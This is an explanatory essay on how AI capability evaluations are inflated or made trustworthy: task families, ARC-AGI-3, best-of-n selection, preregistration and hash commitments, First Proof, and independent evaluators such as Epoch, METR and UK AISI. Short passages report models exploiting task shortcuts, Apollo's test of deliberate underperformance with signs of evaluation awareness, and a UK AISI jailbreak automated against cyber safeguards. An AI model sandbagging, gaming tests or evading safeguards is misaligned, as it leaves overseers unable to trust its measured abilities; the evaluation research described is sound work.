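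Both methods need a reasonable number of families. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 for the usual correction. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that even the corrected intervals were too narrow on small tests. It recommends a Bayesian model that estimates how much performance varies between groups.

Researchers use the same principle to check predictions, such as a curve that predicts a model's success from the length of a task. To test the curve, they leave out one family, fit the curve to the other 79, predict the results for the missing family, and repeat until every family has been left out once. Leaving out single tasks would make the curve look more accurate than it is, because near-copies of each missing task would remain in the data. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, leaves out whole families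 for this reason when it checks its time-horizon estimates.

Testers can choose a harness's prompts and tools in the same way, by developing them on some families and scoring them on another. But this only guards against testers fitting the prompts and tools to the tasks used for scoring, because the model may still have trained on every family.

### ARC-AGI and unfamiliar rules

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, are designed to make every task a new family. In the first two versions, each task gives the model a few pairs of colored grids. The model must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule, and the foundation keeps the official test tasks private.

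By 2026 the foundation had decided this was not enough. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the current version, argues that a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers with a program, and train on the solutions until few private tasks are really unfamiliar. The foundation believes this has happened, perhaps unintentionally. It cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 received the grids as plain numbers and matched them to the benchmark's usual colors, although the prompt didn't name the benchmark or explain which number stood for which color. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material, but that material may have been only the public tasks.

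ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The model receives no instructions and must discover the controls, rules and goal by playing. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them solved every level. The benchmark has 25 public games to show the format, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models through their developers' servers, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The designers deliberately gave the private games different mechanics from the public ones.

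The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a typical successful person. For each level the model completes, its score is the square of the ratio of the person's actions to the model's, up to a cap slightly above human efficiency. If the person took 10 actions and the model 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels have more weight. A very low score can therefore mean either that the model failed levels or that it completed them inefficiently.

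When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best commercial model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward its own notes. The model scored 99.9% with a second harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In one run with that harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

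The two harnesses give different measurements. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, which used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness and 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. Even if each of the 55 games counts as one independent observation, the standard error of the 62.7% is at most about 6.5 points.

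The result is harder to place on the ladder. Each private game has new rules, which points to the fourth rung. But developers had months to study the public games and could have trained on imitations of them. If OpenAI did so, the private games were closer to new questions in a known family. ARC Prize regards Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalization, but notes that the games, unlike much real work, have fixed rules and definite goals.

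Comparing public and private scores might help detect such preparation, but only if the two sets' relative difficulty is known. The April paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones. The foundation's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, with lower expected scores for models. A model may therefore score higher on the semi-private games just because they are easier.

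### Where one family ends

Researchers have not agreed on how to draw the boundary between families. Sun and colleagues treat all problems from one generator as a family, which is clear but works only for problems that a program writes. ARC-AGI-3's designers used a test based on program length. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test is more general, but it measures similarity between solutions in code, and two games might be alike to a model for other reasons.

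A more direct test of whether two groups of tasks belong to the same family would be to train a model on one and see whether it improves on the other. By that standard, Spiesberger and colleagues' results place the separate benchmarks MBPP and HumanEval in one family, and Hu and colleagues' results would even place parts of mathematics and programming in one. The answer also depends on the model and the training method. For example, training on variations of MBPP exercises raised the HumanEval score, but training on exact copies did not.

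Two new families can also produce opposite results. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, the foundation had researchers build harnesses around three of its public games and then tested the harnesses on the others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another. Neither game was among the original three. A tester who used only one of these two games could have concluded either that the harness worked almost perfectly or that it was useless.

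The choice of boundary also changes the statistics. If someone merged the 80 families in the earlier example into 40 and ρ stayed at 0.5, the 230 tasks would count as about 68 independent ones instead of 119. ρ would probably fall, though, because the merged families would contain less similar tasks. Testers can handle this uncertainty by publishing their grouping and computing the error bar under both a narrower and a broader grouping. If the conclusion holds under both, the exact boundary doesn't matter much.

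### When familiar families are enough

Many users may never need a model to handle a new family of tasks. A company that wants to extract totals from invoices should test a model on new invoices, and the model's score on unfamiliar games is almost irrelevant. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge a broader objection that developers could train models on all common tasks, and those models would be useful even if their abilities carried over poorly to other tasks. They reply that developers should then state that the test resembles the training material. They add that filling in gaps between familiar examples may not work as well as real generalization.

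The objection is right when the target claim names the families, as it does for the invoices. But developers usually make broader claims, such as that a model is good at programming, and the buyer's tasks may not be among those the developer prepared for. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of familiar tasks and 40% of unfamiliar ones. It will succeed on 85% overall if one task in ten is unfamiliar, and on 65% if half are. A buyer who knows the mix can weight the two scores accordingly, but needs a test of new families to get the score for unfamiliar tasks.

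## What does fixing the rules in advance add, and what has to be fixed?

Even when a private test consists of unfamiliar task families, the testers still have to choose the prompt, tools, time limit, number of attempts and scoring rule. If they make those choices after seeing results, they can inflate the score even when acting in good faith.

In a hypothetical example, a team runs its new model on 500 private questions and gets 68%. The engineers expected a higher score, so they read through the failures. The model ran out of time on some questions, so they raise the time limit. They add a line to the prompt asking the model to check its work, and keep it because the score rises. Another change lowers the score, so they undo it. After ten runs, they publish the best result, 73%, with an accurate description of the final settings. Each change had a sensible reason. An outsider who reran the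 final settings on the same questions would probably get a similar score, so even a successful replication wouldn't reveal that the team had chosen those settings after seeing results on the same questions.

### The best of ten

Call each combination of prompt, settings and harness a configuration. Suppose the team's ten configurations are equally good, and each would get 70% on an unlimited supply of similar questions. On 500 questions, each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500), or 2.05 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the errors are independent, the best score therefore overstates the model's ability by an average of

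1.54 × 2.05 ≈ 3.2 points

| Configurations tried | Average overstatement, 500 questions | Average overstatement, 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 2.6 |

A gain of a few points can support a false claim of progress. Suppose the developer knows that its previous model has a true success rate of 70%. A score above 73.4% would usually count as a significant improvement. A new model that is no better has about a 5% chance of scoring that high in a single run, but a 40% chance if the developer takes the best of ten independent runs.

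In practice the errors are correlated, because every configuration answers the same questions. If the correlation is r, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − r). It falls from 3.2 points to 2.2 with a correlation of 0.5, and to 1.4 with a correlation of 0.8. But a team that combines the changes that raised its score can overfit by much more, as the majority-vote attack on leaderboards showed.

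If some configurations really are better than others, trying ten is a good way to find a better one. The winner's score will still tend to be too high, but the team can get a fair score by running the winning configuration once on questions the team has not used.

Checking for errors in only one direction has a similar effect. Suppose an automatic grader marks 10 correct answers wrong and 10 wrong answers correct. The mistakes cancel out, so a model that deserves 70% gets 70%. If the team reviews only the failures, it finds the 10 answers that deserved credit and raises the score to 72%, which is 2 points too high even though every correction was right.

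Choices like these can reverse a conclusion. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to be drawn towards a number mentioned beforehand. The versions differed in model family, prompt, questions and treatment of outliers, among other things. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could have picked three model families that gave the same result and presented them as a robustness check. Vaccaro argues that this kind of selection is especially tempting with AI because another run takes seconds, costs pennies and leaves no trace in the published paper.

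### What the plan has to name

A precommitment prevents this by fixing the choices before any results come in. It has to be specific enough that a stranger could run the test from it and check afterwards whether the team followed it.

| What to fix | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model repairs at least 70% of bugs of this kind | Fitting the claim to the result |
| Model version | Exact identifier, reasoning effort and access date | Switching to a version that did better |
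| Tasks and exclusions | These 500 tasks, minus any whose official solution fails its own tests | Dropping tasks because the model failed them |
| Harness | The code, tools and full text of the prompts | Rewriting prompts after a low score |
| Budget | Two hours and $20 per task | Extending the limits until more tasks succeed |
| Attempts | One per task | Counting the best of several attempts as one |
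| Scoring | Hidden software tests, or a named version of a model as judge | Switching to a more lenient grader |
| Failed runs | One rerun after a server error; a timeout counts as a failure | Rerunning only the disappointing cases |
| Comparison | The previous model, with the same harness and budget | Choosing a weak rival |
| Stopping rule | Stop after all 500 tasks | Stopping while ahead |
| Publication | Results by 1 March, whatever they are | Burying a bad result |

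The stopping rule has to be fixed in advance because repeatedly checking the results and stopping when they look significant makes a false positive more likely. Suppose a team compares two equally good models, checks the results after every 20% of the tasks, and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. The team then has about a 14% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist.

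The promise to publish should cover every model the team tests under the plan, because publishing only the best of many variants brings back the best-of-ten problem.

Researchers have begun to turn such lists into standard forms. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators register their plan in a time-stamped repository at the end of the third phase, and at the end of the sixth they file a report explaining every departure from it. The registration may be private if the test is sensitive. The paper's six worked examples don't show whether the procedure reduces bias, because five are reconstructions of existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, already registers evaluations in advance and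 says one reason is that it speeds up the work.

Vaccaro's template also requires a history of the pilot tests, including how many prompts the researchers tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. Researchers must label each analysis as either confirmatory (testing a prediction) or exploratory. Vaccaro designed the template for experiments on how AI agents behave, and considers ordinary benchmarks less vulnerable because their tasks and metrics are fixed. That is less true of agent benchmarks, where the tester usually still has to choose a harness and a budget.

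NIST's draft guidance AI 800-2, which it opened for comment in January 2026, covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science refers people who test agents to it for matters such as harness design. NIST's practices are voluntary, so their effect will depend partly on whether buyers and regulators ask for them.

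### Proving the date

A plan on the team's own computer proves little, because the team could edit it later. The simplest solution is to deposit it in a public registry that records the date, such as the Open Science Framework, which lets researchers keep a plan hidden until they choose to release it. A team that doesn't want to hand over secret tasks can publish a cryptographic hash instead:

1. Put the plan, the tasks and the code in one file, and add a long random string.
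2. Run the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a code of 64 characters.
3. Publish the code somewhere that records the date and that the team can't alter.
4. After the test, release the file, so that anyone can compute its hash and compare.

Changing one comma in the file would produce a completely different code, and no one knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. The random string stops outsiders from working out a short plan by hashing likely guesses. If the tasks have to stay secret after the test, the team can show the file to an auditor instead of releasing it.

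A matching hash proves that the file existed by the recorded date, but the team could already have run the test by then. For example, it could try ten configurations in private, write and register a plan around the winner, then run the winner again. Carro and colleagues call this covert "post-registration". They suggest that reviewers can discourage it by requiring small changes to the plan, which a team with finished results would find hard to make.

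A team could also publish the hashes of ten plans and later reveal only the one that worked. A registry can prevent this by listing all of a team's deposits and eventually opening them. Unreported trial runs are harder to detect. Vaccaro's pilot history depends on the researchers' honesty, although usage logs held by another company could help confirm it.

### What happened when heart trials had to register

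Medicine has much more experience with registration than AI does. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards (8%). All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their main outcome in a public database, ClinicalTrials.gov, before publication.

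Among the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, close to the 57% for the earlier trials. The exact number depends on whether the 12 include the 2 trials that succeeded on their main outcome. This is the most persuasive part of the study because it doesn't depend on comparing two periods.

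The comparison between the periods is much weaker, and Kaplan and Irvin say that their design can't show causation. Ordinary heart care improved over the years, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. The institute also became more closely involved in designing trials, and standards for reporting results became stricter. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. For example, the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed, so later treatments did not face tougher comparisons in that respect.

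The timing of registration is another problem. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then, so many of them probably registered partway through, when the investigators may already have known something about how the trial was going.

Registration also spread slowly. The systematic review *Registration of published randomized trials* estimated that the share of published trials that were registered at all rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015.

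The lesson for AI is limited because AI evaluations take much less time and effort than large heart trials. An AI team can run an evaluation, see the results, and then register it as new, all in an afternoon, which nobody could do secretly with a large heart trial. Registration alone therefore gives less protection in AI.

### Registering for the next model

Researchers can rule out secret trial runs by registering their plan before the model exists. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose this for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to classify documents. P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until the result becomes statistically significant. The researcher develops the method on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first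 qualifying model released.

The Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon team tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The answer should be none, because they predate widely available chatbots. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two consecutive days, judging by 100 pairs of food diaries. The answer is about half the time. The team ran 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. It counted a result as inflated if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or picked the second day as the lower-calorie one at least 53% of the time.

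The team then checked whether each configuration that inflated the result on one model also inflated it on the next model released. For the reviews, 17 of 23 inflated results did not recur on the next model, and for the diaries 32 of 44 did not, or about 73% in each case. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 54% to 88% for the reviews and 58% to 84% for the diaries. The team also followed its own protocol by registering its plan on March 25, 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven configurations that had inflated the result on the previous model, six did not do so on Grok.

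The protocol still blocked at least 60% of inflated results when the team simulated a researcher who deliberately registered the most promising configuration. When the team added real effects to the diary data, a run on the next model detected them about as often as a repeat run on the same model. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited two weeks on average for a qualifying model.

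The 73% is less impressive given how often a configuration would cross the threshold anyway. In the published diary results, 24% of all valid combinations of model and configuration crossed it. Of the combinations that crossed it on one model, 27% crossed it again on the next, so crossing once barely helped predict the next result. Most of the inflated diary results were probably small flukes, as in the best-of-ten example, and a fresh set of diaries might have exposed them just as well as a new model. Only 2 of the 44 reached 59%, the team's level for statistical significance. In the reviews, by contrast, 12% of all combinations crossed the threshold, but 26% of those that crossed it once did so again, so some configurations seem to have had a real bias that persisted across models.

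For capability claims, this method suits outside groups that test every new release under a standing plan. It gives much less assurance when developers test their own models, because they have each model well before release and can privately try configurations on it.

### Sealed answers and unsolved problems

Testers can also keep the answers secret. Organisers of machine-learning competitions have long done this, while announcing the metric and the deadline. In many contests, entrants see their scores on one part of the hidden data while the contest runs, and the organisers use the rest for the final ranking, so entrants can overfit only to the first part. The winner's final score still tends to be too high because it is the best of many. If 1,000 entrants were equally good, with a true accuracy of 70%, the top score on 500 final questions would be about 6.6 points too high on average, assuming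 independent errors. The organisers can correct for this by running the winning entry again on fresh data.

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI on research mathematics, began with sealed answers but no fixed rules for entrants. In February 2026, the mathematicians released ten problems that they had solved in their own work but never published. They posted the proofs in encrypted form and let anyone try the problems before revealing the proofs on February 13. They said this was not yet a benchmark because it had too few questions and no grading scheme.

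OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) shows how much the missing rules mattered. The company ran a model that was still in training, and its staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked promising. They asked the model to expand some proofs after experts commented, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI believed at least five of the ten proofs were probably correct. It had also thought its answer to the second problem was likely right, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary. It acknowledged that the process was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

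A correct proof is still correct whatever rules the team followed, so the exercise was good evidence that the model could solve some research problems with this kind of help. But it didn't give a success rate for the model working alone. For some of the other submissions, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, it was also hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done without guidance from mathematicians.

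*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes rules that the organisers fixed for a second batch of ten problems. Each system had one attempt at the problems and 24 hours to finish, with no human help. The organisers ran the tests themselves and committed in advance to publishing all the answers, logs and costs. Expert referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. The mathematicians who contributed problems also had to register a statement of how difficult and novel each proof was, so that once an AI had solved a problem, nobody could decide it had been easy. At least one of the four systems solved 7 of the 10 problems.

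For the third batch, in October, the organisers introduced negative marks for wrong answers. Entrants need to know about this rule beforehand because it affects whether a system should guess or leave a question blank. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of the 10 new problems and ProofCouncil, an academic harness that uses several models, solved 9. The rules limited time but not spending, and ProofCouncil cost $1,888 compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra, so the gap partly reflects the budget. The gap could also be luck, since a score of 7 out of 10 has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

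Some tests go further and use problems that nobody has solved. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. Every model gets the same harness and $300 per problem, and they report results for the whole set. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

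They designed the test partly in response to the mathematician Terence Tao, who had complained that when AI is tried on open problems, "successes are announced and failures are not." Because they fixed the list of problems in advance, their success rate takes the failures into account. But they concede that contamination remains possible, because a model may have been trained on earlier papers that contain most of an argument, even if nobody had put it together.

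### Debugging and elicitation

A rigid plan can also produce a bad measurement. Suppose a faulty harness cuts off long answers, so a model that could solve 70% of the tasks scores 40%. A team that followed its plan exactly would publish the 40%. Fixing the elicitation method in advance raises a similar problem, because testers often have to experiment with a new model to learn which prompts and tools suit it. These errors matter most when a developer uses the score to decide whether a model is dangerous, since a misleadingly low score could lead the developer to omit safeguards.

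Testers can avoid most of these problems by setting aside separate tasks for development. Carro and colleagues recommend deciding at the start which tests will track progress and which will measure the final model. A team with 600 tasks could use 100 to fix bugs and try as many prompts as it likes, then freeze the harness and run it once on the other 500. For a model with a true rate of 70%, losing those 100 tasks raises the standard error from 1.9 to 2.0 points. That increase is small compared with the average overstatement it avoids, which can be as much as 3.2 points.

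The registered plan can fix a procedure for finding the final prompt instead of the prompt itself, such as 40 hours of work by two engineers on the development tasks. The team can then deposit the resulting harness before the scored run. Every model in a comparison should get the same allowance. If someone finds a better harness later, the team can report its score as exploratory and confirm it on unused tasks. Even an exploratory success matters for a safety decision, because it shows that the model can do the task at least some of the time.

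Some faults will appear only in the scored run. When one does, the team should record what it changed, why, and whether it had already seen the scores. It should also publish the results both with and without the change. Ideally, the person who fixes the harness sees the error messages but not which answers were right. The same fix should apply to every task and every model, so that nobody repairs only the failures.

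Thomas and colleagues' study includes a small disclosed deviation from its registered plan. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 shortly before the team registered the plan, which did not list it among the models already tested. The team added it anyway and explained this in a footnote. The addition affects one of the headline results. Seven configurations produced inflated results on GPT-5.4, and six of those results did not carry over to Grok. Since the team published all its results, a reader can redo the comparison with the previous model, GPT-5.3, which had five inflated results, none of which carried over. The deviation therefore made the protocol look slightly worse.

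## What changes when someone other than the developer runs the test?

A developer can try ten configurations and register a plan around the best one, leaving no trace of the trials outside the company. This is much harder when someone else runs the test, because an outside group usually chooses its own prompt, budget and number of attempts. It also has no product to sell, so it has less reason to withhold a low score or accept a doubtful answer.

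The handling of doubtful answers can change a result a lot. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then cut the estimate to about 6 after people reviewed the model's successes and disqualified those that exploited a shortcut. OpenAI's own staff could have done the same review, but they would have had a conflict of interest because it roughly halved their company's result.

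Having an outsider run a test doesn't fix flaws in the test itself. If the answers to a public test have leaked into a model's training data, any competent outsider using the same questions will get the same inflated score as the developer. Likewise, the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified are still faulty when a university runs them. When the two scores agree, the developer probably ran the test fairly, but the agreement isn't evidence that the test is any good.

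### Degrees of independence

People call many different arrangements independent. Five questions help to separate them.

| Question | Weaker independence | Stronger independence |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The developer, which can decline to hire the evaluator again | Donors, a government or a shared fund |
| Who chooses the tasks? | The developer picks the benchmarks | The evaluator writes its own tasks and keeps them private |
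| Who controls access? | The developer can withdraw it at any time | The evaluator uses the public product, or has guaranteed access |
| Who runs the model? | The developer runs it and sends the outputs | The evaluator runs it and keeps the logs |
| Who may edit the report? | The developer approves the text | The evaluator has the last word |

An evaluator that AI companies don't pay may still depend on them. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report. But AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, including for research and engineering. A company that disliked a report could withdraw both.

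More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work within AI companies. The letter says that the companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings. It also asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, and for protection from retaliatory lawsuits. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

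Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is too small and unpredictable to fund this work, and proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, would get it started. No single company could then punish an evaluator by cutting off its income. The companies as a group might still prefer lenient evaluators, so it would matter who decides on the grants.

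### When outsiders reran the same test

The most direct way to find out how much independence matters is to have an outsider repeat a test that developers have already reported. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, did this for GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions. It took the best model from each of eight developers, among those it had tested itself, and compared the published score with its own. For each model it computed

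z = (published score − Epoch's score) / Epoch's standard error

and called the gap significant if z was beyond 1.96 in either direction. For GPT-5, z is (85.7 − 84.5)/2.2, or about 0.55.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
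| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the gaps was significant, and Epoch concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically. It also found no signs that developers had used majority voting, which means asking a model the same question many times and submitting its most common answer.

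The test was not very sensitive, however. With standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, a gap had to exceed roughly 4 to 6 points to be significant, so a developer that inflated its score by 3 points would usually have passed. The results are more informative when combined. Mistral had published no score, so Epoch used one from another evaluator that the company endorsed. Of the other seven models, six had published scores higher than Epoch's. If higher and lower were equally likely, at least six of seven would be higher about 6% of the time. The published scores were 1.1 points higher on average. Epoch's errors alone, treated as independent, give that average a standard error of about 1.0, so the true average gap could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 3 points.

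The large developers' choice of settings seems to have added at most a point or two to their GPQA Diamond scores, which is reassuring for a reader judging how far a self-reported score might be off. But developers have few settings to choose on a multiple-choice science test, and Epoch warns that the result may not carry over to other benchmarks. The questions are also public, so any contamination would have raised both the self-reported and the independent scores.

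### FrontierMath and o3

On FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch also created, the outside score was far below the developer's. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50.

Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's funding until 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch later said it should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership, particularly with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. In a statement quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch said that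 its contract had limited what it could disclose. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

That agreement covered training but not adaptive reuse, and outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had used the scores to guide its work. OpenAI staff said that the problems had not guided o3's development at all. The holdout set was supposed to settle such doubts, but Epoch's lead mathematician said in January 2025 that it did not exist yet, in a post linked from *bruce's shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. Even a finished set of 50 problems could have revealed only greatly inflated scores. For a model that scores about 25%, the gap between its scores on the 50 unseen problems and the other 250 would have to be around 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

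OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch published its own result on 18 April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The released model solved about 10% of the problems. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes three reasons Epoch suggested for the gap between the two results: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing time, or run the model on a different set of problems. OpenAI had an older version of the benchmark with 180 problems, and Epoch used a newer one with 290. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*, reports a fourth explanation, that OpenAI had tuned the released model for speed, so Epoch was testing a different version.

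The difference in problem sets can't account for the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. Even if the newer set kept all 180 problems and added 110 that the model couldn't solve, those 45 answers would still give a score of 15.5% on the 290 problems. Luck is an even worse explanation, because the standard error of the difference between the two scores is less than 4 points.

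There is better evidence that computing time contributed to the gap. OpenAI's December results included a lower figure that roughly matched Epoch's, and OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that o3 passed 25% only with aggressive computing settings, according to Dataconomy (2025). The harness probably mattered too. For the smaller o3-mini, OpenAI reported over 32% when it prompted the model to use a Python tool, while Epoch got 11% with its own harness, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch could not say how much each factor contributed, because it did not fully know OpenAI's methods and had tested only the released o3.

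Both o3 scores may well have been accurate. An unreleased version scored 25% with a very large budget, while the 10% score was closer to the performance a customer could buy in April. The headline caused the trouble because it gave readers no reason to expect a difference between the two.

The FrontierMath name now also covers FrontierMath Erdős, the set of open Erdős problems. No sponsor can hold the solutions, because nobody has solved the problems. Every model also gets the same harness and budget, so readers don't have to guess at the settings as they did with o3.

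### Can outsiders get the best out of a model?

Developers could instead conclude from o3 that the outside test was too weak, which is their most serious objection to independent evaluation. The company that built a model knows which tools and prompts suit it, while an outsider with a crude harness or a small budget may report that the model can't do something it can.

OpenAI's guidance from May 2026 gives an example from its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model practises attacks. An attack takes many steps, and the record of them eventually becomes too long for the model to handle. GPT-5.5 did better when the harness used compaction, which keeps the relevant information as the record grows. An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model.

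Budgets can have a similar effect. In cyber-range tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should describe such a score as performance with the harness and budget used, or as a lower bound on the model's ability.

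It also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If each attempt costs $20 and works 5% of the time, an attacker who can keep trying will need 20 attempts on average, for a total of $400. That is cheap enough to be a concern, even though a 5% success rate may look harmless.

How much the objection matters depends on the claim being tested. OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible harness if the claim is about what a model can do, and a shared setup with equal budgets if the claim is that one model beats another. If the claim is that safeguards hold, the test should include the best attack a determined adversary could mount. Outsiders can be good at finding such attacks. UK AISI's experts found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness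 that applied the jailbreak automatically.

The objection justifies sharing knowledge with evaluators much better than it justifies leaving the test to the developer. OpenAI already gives evaluators advice on elicitation and asks them to run its models in Codex at least once. An evaluator who relied only on such advice would be letting the company choose the settings. Evaluators can avoid this by running both a common harness and the developer's preferred one, and publishing both scores. ARC Prize did something similar when it reported GPT-6 Astra's scores with two harnesses.

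Outside evaluators need some things that only the developer can provide. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and too little time, which makes their results less rigorous. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it.

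Apollo, another outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if it understood that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered the questions correctly. But OpenAI had also let Apollo read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of the samples it showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment evaluation, compared with none in the control condition. Apollo could therefore report a reason for caution along with the reassuring result, which it could not have done from the answers alone.

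### Access and redaction at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Outsiders would instead see that information and publish their conclusions.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's development of new models. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed much of the increase to AI.

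Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

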